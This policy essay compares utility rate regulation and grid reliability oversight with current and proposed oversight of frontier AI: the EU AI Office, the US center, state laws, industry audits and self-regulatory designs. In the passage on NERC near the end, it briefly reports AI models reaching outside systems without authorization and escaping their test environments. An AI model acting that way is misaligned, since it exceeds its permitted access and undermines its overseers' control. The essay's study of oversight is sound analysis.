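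The researchers examined 1,349 major rate reviews involving 186 electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. They compared the returns on equity that commissions allowed with and without an advocate, adjusting for interest rates, fuel costs, state politics and lasting differences between states. They also accounted for how utilities time their requests, since a utility may wait to ask for an increase if it expects strong opposition.

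Having an advocate was associated with an allowed return 0.45 percentage points lower. For a utility with $1.75 billion of equity, the average in 2007, that difference is worth $7.9 million a year, several times the cost of a typical advocate's office. It would save the average household only about $6 a year. Utilities facing an advocate were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in a given year.

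A state whose politics favor consumers may both create an advocate and choose stricter commissioners, which makes the advocate's effect hard to isolate. Fremeth and colleagues tried to address this by using the presence of a state ombudsman, an official who handles complaints against the government, to predict whether a state had an advocate. The estimated effect grew to 0.83 points. But they chose ombudsmen because these offices probably reflect pro-consumer politics, and the same politics could influence commissioners directly. The larger estimate is therefore no more reliable than the smaller one.

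The study's estimate of how advocates affect the division of costs between households and businesses is weaker still, because it depends on just three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007. The estimated shift in costs saved the average household $42 a year, or 3.6 percent, a figure that RMI, an energy research group, cites in a guide for policymakers. The study also found no clear link between the size of a commission's staff and the returns it allowed, although staff size is a poor guide to whether staff opposed the utility in a particular case.

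Lower returns aren't always better for customers. According to Utility Dive, utilities argue that lower returns can hurt their credit ratings and so raise borrowing costs, which customers eventually pay. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that a permanent, paid opponent changes what commissions decide. It covers ordinary rate reviews, and advocates may have less effect on special contracts with data centers, where secrecy and short proceedings leave them with less information and time.

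### Settlements

Parties often settle a rate case before the commission decides it. A settlement can save months of hearings, and people who know the utility well may write more practical terms than a commission would. The commission must still approve the settlement. Ohio's commission asks whether capable parties bargained seriously, whether the whole package benefits customers and the public, and whether it violates any important regulatory principle. In the data-center case, it had to choose between two rival settlements, so it heard arguments against both. A commission that receives a single unopposed settlement has much less evidence and argument to weigh.

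Parties to a settlement can agree to shift costs onto people who aren't part of the case. An Ohio settlement can affect transmission costs in Maryland, for example, but Maryland households would not normally be parties to an Ohio case. Settlement talks are also usually confidential, so the public may see the final terms but not what each party gave up for them. A party that refuses to settle may also end up with worse terms. BPA's staff once proposed a higher rate for smelters that had not supported a compromise with the agency.

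Objectors can still go to court. In *Association of Public Agency Customers v. Bonneville Power Administration* (2013), the Ninth Circuit upheld a settlement between BPA and many of its customers over the association's objections. An objector in that position has to persuade judges to undo a deal that most of the affected parties support.

### BPA's payments to its last smelters

In June 2005 BPA decided to help the three aluminum companies it still served. Under contracts signed a year later, it would pay them up to $59 million a year for five years instead of supplying power. The companies would buy electricity on the open market, and BPA would pay them the difference between the market price and the low rate it charged public utilities. The contracts limited both the quantity of electricity covered and the payment per megawatt-hour.

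BPA forecast a market price of $42 a megawatt-hour, and its average rate for public utilities in 2007 was $27.33. The difference of $14.67 on 560 average megawatts comes to about $72 million a year, so the companies would have received the full $59 million. BPA acknowledged that its other customers would pay higher rates as a result.

Electric cooperatives that bought power from BPA challenged the payments. Alcoa also sued, because it wanted actual power at a rate based on BPA's costs. In *Pacific Northwest Generating Cooperative v. Dept. of Energy* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that BPA could refuse to serve the smelters, but if it chose to serve them, it had to offer its standard industrial rate first. That rate averaged about $45 in 2007, more than the forecast market price, so it would not have helped the smelters. BPA had based the payments on a rate below both.

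The court struck down the payments because federal law required BPA to charge "the lowest possible rates to consumers consistent with sound business principles". BPA had cited its long relationship with the smelters and the value of their jobs to local economies. The judges called these reasons laudable but said they did not further BPA's business interests. The court did not object to cash payments in principle, since paying cash can be safer than delivering power to a customer that might not pay for it.

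Two weeks later BPA proposed a new payment to Alcoa of up to $31.9 million over nine months. This time it used the industrial rate, which had fallen to $32.70 while the forecast market price had risen to $48.05. It gave the public less than a week to comment and signed on January 9, 2009. When customers sued again, BPA argued that "sound business principles" was too vague a standard for a court to apply. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Pacific Northwest Generating Cooperative v. Bonneville Power Administration* (2010), an amended version of an August 2009 ruling, because judges already decide whether rates are "just and reasonable", which is no more precise.

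BPA lost mainly because the record contained little evidence to support its decision. It said Alcoa might become a valuable customer again, even though BPA's direct industrial load had been shrinking for years, and it had not estimated how likely this was or how much it would be worth. BPA also claimed there was an emergency, yet it waited until March to sign a similar deal with a second aluminum company that had already announced a likely closure. It had not considered whether a smaller payment would be enough, and Alcoa would spend the money on power from BPA's competitors. The judges wrote that they might well have deferred to BPA if it had done a reasonable business analysis.

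BPA's next contract, signed in December 2009, supplied physical power at the industrial rate. BPA had adopted an "Equivalent Benefits" test, under which it would serve a smelter only if it expected the benefits to at least equal the costs. It forecast a net gain of about $10,000 over the first 17 months, or a quarter of a cent per megawatt-hour on the full 320 average megawatts.

A forecast that close to zero looks suspicious, and BPA may have chosen the longest period for which the contract still passed its test. Industrial customers said BPA had underestimated what it could earn on the open market by about $20 million. Opponents also objected that BPA had counted a "demand shift" as a benefit. Keeping the smelter open would raise the region's power prices, so BPA would earn more on its other sales, but other buyers would have to pay that extra revenue.

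In *Alcoa, Inc. v. Bonneville Power Administration* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld Bonneville's sale of power to Alcoa. The judges said Bonneville did not have to maximize its profits and had answered every objection in writing. They refused to consider weather reports that opponents had not presented to Bonneville. They also rejected the claim that Bonneville's real purpose was to subsidize jobs, because Bonneville's written decision expressly disclaimed that reason.

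Only 11 months earlier, BPA had openly cited jobs as a reason for helping Alcoa. Judges can check that an agency's stated reason is lawful and supported by evidence, but they can seldom tell whether it is the real reason. The lawsuits still improved the result for other customers, because BPA went from giving Alcoa $31.9 million to selling it power at a price that BPA expected to cover its costs.

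Bonneville Power Administration's *Power Sales Agreement Offer to Alcoa, Inc* (2012) defends a much longer contract for 300 average megawatts, from January 2013 to September 2022. Cheap natural gas had pushed the market price below the industrial rate, so BPA now expected Alcoa to pay more than other buyers would. It forecast a gain of $89.9 million, or about $3.50 a megawatt-hour, including savings on transmission and the value of being able to cut Alcoa's supply in an emergency.

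BPA based this forecast as far as possible on models from its rate cases, in which opponents could demand data and cross-examine witnesses. It also left out the demand shift, since Alcoa could probably keep running on power from another supplier. Both choices made the estimate more credible than the one from 2009. BPA's better methods explain only part of the change, however, because falling gas prices had also made the sale much easier to justify.

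Customers objected mainly to the contract's length. BPA expected more than half of the gain by September 2015, and one group warned that by 2022 "things become murky". BPA replied that Alcoa could buy cheaper power elsewhere for seven years and would reject a shorter deal. BPA also answered a comment that it was offering the contract only because Alcoa had sued over a separate settlement. The contract included a section on employment levels, which suggests BPA still cared about jobs even though it could not use them to justify the sale. Alcoa idled the smelter in 2020, two years before the contract was due to end.

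The customers who had won in court still wanted their money back. The 2006 contracts barred both sides from recovering anything if a court voided the deal. The cooperatives had asked for a clause requiring refunds, but BPA had refused. Bonneville Power Administration (2011) concluded that the contracts prevented it from reclaiming the payments. In *ICNU v. BPA* (2014), the Ninth Circuit accepted that conclusion for the 2006 contracts but told BPA to reconsider whether to seek repayment of the 2009 payments.

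Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented in part, arguing that BPA had no authority to apply the waiver in this way. A strong practical argument for his position is that, if such waivers are valid, an agency can protect an unlawful payment by promising in advance never to ask for it back.

### Delay, cost and deference

Court review came too late to stop most of the payments. Three and a half years passed between BPA's decision to help the smelters and the first ruling against it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the sale under the December 2009 contract 17 months after the contract's first 17 months had ended. It agreed to hear the case because short contracts might otherwise always escape review, but it said it could not undo a sale of power that Alcoa had already used. The average appeal in that court took 16 to 17 months, and a developer can build a data center in about the same time. Judges who later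 find a mistake can order new rates, but they cannot recover the cost of an unneeded power line from a company that has left.

The cost of taking part favors large companies. A consumer advocate's office with a dozen employees has to cover every major utility in the state, so it concentrates on the cases where it can save customers the most. The utility has more lawyers and can generally recover the reasonable cost of a rate case through its rates, so customers often pay for the lawyers on both sides.

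Opponents also depend heavily on the applicant's data. The utility knows its grid and the developer knows its plans, so cases usually start from their numbers. Cross-examination can expose a bad estimate without producing a better one. AEP Ohio's opponents could criticize its one-page planning summary, but they could not easily work out themselves how many new lines the utility needed.

Utilities can also influence a commission outside the hearing. *Power Play*, a study of utilities' political contributions, compares the returns that commissions allowed before and after a 2006 change that let utility holding companies give money directly from corporate funds in 30 states but not in the other 20. It finds that the contributions benefited utilities. The commissions still had to hold hearings and write orders, but if experts testify that a fair return is anywhere from 9.5 to 11 percent, a commission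 can choose a generous figure in that range without making a mistake that a court would recognize.

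## What AI oversight bodies can and cannot take from this

FERC and the state utility commissions can demand evidence, set binding terms and defend their decisions in court. The main bodies that oversee advanced AI in the United States and Britain have much less power. They depend on companies' cooperation, on reports that companies write about themselves, or on a lawsuit after something has gone wrong. The European Commission, by contrast, can test a model without its developer's consent.

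### The main bodies in December 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce their models' risks, and to notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. For the first year, the office could only collect information and hold what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

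EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from any government, and no head of government can dismiss the EU AI Office's director. But the Commission negotiates trade with Washington, so officials who want to fine an American company may meet resistance from colleagues. The office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

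The American counterpart is a small center in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It tests models that developers choose to share but cannot block a release. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. His replacement resigned in July after three months, and the head of the center's parent institute became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

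The center has also stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The British government set up that institute as a research body within its science and technology department and did not give it the power to make companies hand over models.

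Two American states have gone further than the federal government in writing duties into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and gives a role to the state's financial regulator. The attorney general in each state can sue for penalties. But each company writes its own framework, and neither state approves it in advance.

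On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check that monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no legal duties. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since promised to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

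| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | What it can compel | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Documents, model access, corrections, fines | EU courts |
| US center | Commerce Department | Congress | Nothing | Commerce Department, Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British taxpayers | Nothing | Ministers, Parliament |
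| California | Voters elect the attorney general; the governor picks the emergency services director | State budget | Published frameworks, incident reports, penalties of up to $1 million per violation | State courts |
| New York, from 2027 | Voters elect the attorney general; the governor picks the financial regulator | State; the financial regulator charges most of its general costs to industry | Published frameworks, incident reports, penalties | State courts |
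| Accord auditors | Each company | Each company | Only what the company agreed to | A committee of the company's board |

None of these bodies has the bipartisan, multi-member structure that Congress gave FERC. The auditors differ most from an energy regulator, because the company they review hires them, pays them and receives their findings.

### Energy rules and their AI counterparts

Some of the energy rules already apply to AI, mostly in Europe:

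| Energy rule | AI counterpart | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | An explanation of why a developer may or may not release a model | The European Commission must give reasons for its decisions |
| Logged contacts | A public list of meetings with developers | European commissioners and senior staff publish meetings with lobbyists |
| Funded public advocate | A paid expert who can challenge a developer's evidence | Nowhere in the table above |
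| Financial commitment from applicants | A testing fee, bond or insurance before release | Nowhere in the table above |
| Compulsory data | Documents, access to models, incident reports | EU; California; New York from 2027 |
| Industry-drafted standards with public approval | Safety standards that a government body approves | Partly in the EU |
| Appeal to courts | Review of orders and penalties | EU and the two states |

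The lack of published reasons has mattered most in the United States, where the government has stopped models without having a regulator for them. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5 after release, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

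Stopping those models may have been right, but without written reasons outsiders can't tell, and a competitor can't work out what it should do differently. BPA lost twice in court because it could not justify its payments to smelters. A court would have found it much harder to review a restriction that officials negotiated away in private.

Secrecy is easier to justify in AI than it was in most of the energy cases, because a detailed test report could help someone carry out an attack. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest splitting the results into public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details.

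FERC's ban on private contacts would be harder to copy. People who test a model need to talk to the engineers who built it, often daily, and forcing every conversation into a formal filing would make the tests worse. A sensible version would let testers talk freely but log their contacts, and ban private lobbying of whoever decides whether to release the model. Officials writing a general standard, rather than judging one company's model, could consult more freely, as FERC can when it makes rules.

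A public advocate for AI would struggle to afford technical staff. State consumer advocates operate on $1 million to $2 million a year, while Thomas puts the annual pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million, so a typical state office's budget would cover only one or two. The advocate would also find it harder to decide what to argue for. Households in a rate case nearly all want lower bills, but the public wants both useful AI and protection from it, and people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserved seats for public interest groups and protected funding for studies of privacy and other rights, which would at least give critics a permanent place in oversight.

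The minimum payments Ohio requires from data centers work because the utility knows roughly what a power line costs, but nobody has a comparable figure for the damage an AI model might do. A bond or insurance policy could cover limited costs, such as repairing computers that a model broke into, but no company could post enough money to cover a very large disaster. Regulators could more easily copy the study fee and charge developers for the cost of testing.

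Fines are also a limited substitute for money up front. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover expects to earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model before finishing the required safety work. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If the developer sees a 50 percent chance of paying it, the expected cost is $750 million, and the early release still looks profitable. The Commission's power to order corrections is a stronger deterrent, since a developer that has to withdraw its model could lose much more than the fine. California's limit of $1 million per violation would hardly affect the decision, and it is less than NERC can fine a utility for each day a violation continues.

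The American center has less power to obtain data than EIA had with the cryptocurrency miners. It lacks EIA's legal authority to compel answers, and it has nothing to withhold from a developer that refuses to cooperate. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies grant access to models at their discretion, one release at a time, under nondisclosure agreements. They suggest multiyear agreements that tie companies' funding to access, including access to models used only inside the company, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

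### Proposals to copy the grid's reliability system

Several proposals would have AI companies write their own standards under government supervision, as electricity companies do through NERC. In CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, cybersecurity adviser Christopher Covino proposes that Congress authorize an industry body to write and enforce standards. A technically competent agency would approve them and request new ones.

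Covino's argument for self-regulation is largely political. He thinks Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block a conventional regulator, while AI companies might accept self-regulation as the lesser of two evils. He expects objections about self-policing and weak standards, and proposes strong government oversight and a formal role for civil society to address them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, is a possible starting point. An article in Lawfare points out that the forum lacks legal authority, mandatory membership and government oversight, which is roughly what NERC lacked before the 2003 blackout.

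Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", which companies would fund and a federal agency could overrule. The paper lists NERC among the models for this body, along with FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google's best argument is that such a body could pay market salaries, which a government agency usually can't.

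Google's plan is generous to members of this organization, and Google would be one of them. Auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own safety framework. The company could propose corrections before the auditors finalized their report and sent it to the organization in confidence. In the Ohio data center case, Google and other companies could challenge AEP Ohio's evidence in public and ask the commission to reconsider. The AI plan as described gives the public no similar way to question an audit. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) objects to the plan on broader grounds, as its title suggests.

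The administration considered a FINRA-like regulator that summer, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but the order stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The September accord kept the outside audits but left out the organization that would have set common rules for them.

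Thomas proposes the most detailed design, which tries to fix two weaknesses in NERC's. Because FERC cannot write a standard itself, NERC faces few consequences for a slow or weak response. Thomas would let the government supervisor set a deadline and impose its own rule if the industry body failed to respond adequately. He would also give independent members a majority on the governing board and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who design the tests.

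Thomas's plan could undo some of this by requiring new independent board members to win majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members. On a board like FINRA's, which has 12 public and 10 industry members, five industry members could block any candidate, because the other five would not be a majority. Thomas wants members whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry keep out people it merely finds difficult.

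Critics disagree about what is wrong with self-regulation. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that companies should advise on standards but not write them, because they may benefit from weak ones. NERC's record gives this some support. Its members moved quickly on duties for data centers but slowly on duties for their own solar and wind plants. Under self-regulation, AI companies would also be voting on their own duties.

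An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that government would gradually take over a private AI oversight body. In 1934, Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in, but it expanded the SEC's control in 1975 after self-regulation fell short. If a private AI body could keep a model off the market, courts would require close government supervision, and the approvals and appeals would take away much of the speed that made the body attractive. Cato would instead create several specialized testing bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject, and leave sanctions to the government. That would work better for biological weapons than for models that evade their developers' control, since no agency specializes in loss of control. Cato would have CAISI handle questions that don't fit one agency.

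Another risk is that nobody will watch the private regulator. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025), a law review article, observes that public scrutiny of NERC faded along with the memory of a deadly blackout in Texas. Thomas's general reply to critics is that Congress could give a government agency high salaries and faster procedures but never has. It has repeatedly given both to private bodies. This explains why Congress might pass his design, but doesn't show that the design would produce strict rules.

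### A new commission without removal protection

If Congress created a federal AI commission that wrote rules, investigated companies and fined them, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one supervising agency over another. He would instead make the private body independent by giving its members staggered terms of more than four years and letting only their own board remove them.

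This protection is only partial. The government supervisor would still have to approve the rules and the budget, and it could veto board candidates. A president who could not fire a board member could tell the supervisor to reject that member's proposals. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons and face court review, so the president would at least have to intervene more openly. Courts might also disregard the board's private status. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of the removal protection for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nominally private body that Google also lists as a model. However, the SEC chose that board's members, while Thomas's board would mostly choose its own.

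ARI relies more on judges. Under its plan, senior officials could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension. That would have been a large improvement on the informal restrictions of 2026. But courts usually can't make a reluctant official issue a justified order, even if they can stop an unjustified one. If commissioners fear that the president will fire them for delaying a popular company's model, they will probably do nothing, and there will be no order to appeal.

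Congress could respond by deciding in advance what happens when the commission fails to act. When FERC lacks a quorum, a utility's proposed rate can take effect automatically, which favors the company. An AI law could do the opposite and keep a model off the market until the commission approved it. ARI's plan is closer to this, since it would stop development or deployment during a dispute over whether a safeguard was good enough. But a president could then block every new model by leaving the commission without a quorum.

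### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Energy regulators start with better measurements than AI oversight bodies do. Engineers may disagree about who should pay for a line, but they can agree that it carries 200 MW. Nguyen and colleagues write that AI has "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models reach the top of a test's scale, and the test then stops distinguishing between them. A result for one version may also not apply after the developer changes the system. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's process and monitoring it continuously, instead of certifying a single version of a model.

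Energy regulators' hardest questions also went beyond measurement, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Ohio's commission had to guess whether Ormet would survive, and AEP treated a minimum payment percentage as the probability that a customer would sign. It helped that the assumptions were on the record, because opponents could then find the errors. AI testers could likewise publish what they expect a model to be able to do and later compare that with what it did.

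Energy regulators have also had to define who is covered. ARI, Google and Thomas would all start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, and ARI would add a requirement of $100 million in annual training costs. Like a 25 MW limit for data centers, such a threshold is easy to apply, but it measures size instead of risk, and a company may be able to stay just below it. Thomas would let the supervisor designate companies that had plainly organized themselves to avoid the rules. Idaho's experience with its list of traits for cryptocurrency miners suggests that companies will complain, with some justification, that such discretion is vague.

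The analogy is weaker for the relationship between regulator and company. A utility has an exclusive territory and recovers its prudent costs, and in return it lets regulators inspect its accounts. AI developers get no guaranteed return and gain by releasing products before their competitors do. They also know far more than their overseers. AEP Ohio knew more than its regulator too when it offered a one-page planning summary, but other utilities and consultants can check a plan for a power line. Expertise in testing the most advanced AI models is concentrated in the companies that make them. Based on Thomas's salary figure, hiring ten engineers would use the American center's whole budget and leave no money for computers.

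Industry funding could close part of this gap, as it does for FERC and NERC. Thomas proposes a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would make the regulator less dependent on any single developer. For illustration, a 0.1 percent charge on $100 billion of computing would raise ten times the center's current budget. Nguyen and colleagues object to letting AI companies pay for standards, and compare company-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in 2008. They would use industry money only for shared testing equipment and pay for standards from neutral sources.

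Time is a more serious difference. Commissions can correct a bad rate later, though BPA's customers never recovered all the money the courts said BPA should not have paid. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and no order can recall the copies. AI regulators also have less time to act before a release. FERC took almost 16 months to reach its main rulings on data centers beside power plants, while reviewers would have up to 30 days with each model under Google's proposal, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it. Full hearings could work for setting standards that apply to many models, but not for reviewing each release.

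NERC is a better comparison for AI oversight than a rate case, because a refund can't reverse a blackout. Grid operators also learn from small failures. After data centers dropped off the grid in Virginia in 2024, NERC published a detailed account of each voltage dip, and regulators used the lessons in later rules. AI developers have had warnings too. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. An independent investigator with compulsory access could publish similarly detailed accounts of these incidents. The timing is less reassuring, since NERC's standards became binding only after 50 million people had lost power.

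### The case for political control

Some people think AI needs more political direction. A decision to release a model that could help hackers involves national security, economic growth and relations with other countries, and tests can't determine how much of one is worth giving up for another. Voters can remove a president who gets this wrong, but not an expert panel. Presidents can also act faster than a commission, as the restrictions on Fable 5 showed.

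The administration has largely followed this approach. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a task force on AI that has 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Supporters of closer ties between the White House and the Commerce Department's center say those ties could bring the center more attention and money, which it needs.

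Some people also oppose self-regulation for democratic reasons and want elected officials in charge. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports a private AI regulator but cites an earlier Examiner article that called such bodies opaque and unaccountable. Cato likewise wants the government to make any decision that keeps a company out of the market.

These arguments are persuasive about how much risk to accept, which is a choice for Congress and the president, but much weaker about what a test found. An election doesn't change whether a model can write a working cyberattack, and a president who has promised growth or works closely with the companies has a reason to prefer a reassuring result. Energy law separates policy choices from factual findings fairly well. A legislature can order customers to subsidize a nuclear plant, but only by passing a law, and the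 commission's engineers can still testify to what the plant costs.

Political accountability also requires voters to know what officials decided and why. Critics of the center's new reporting line told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute its findings. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and the reporting line alone is not evidence of it. But outsiders can't check while the reports remain unpublished. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.
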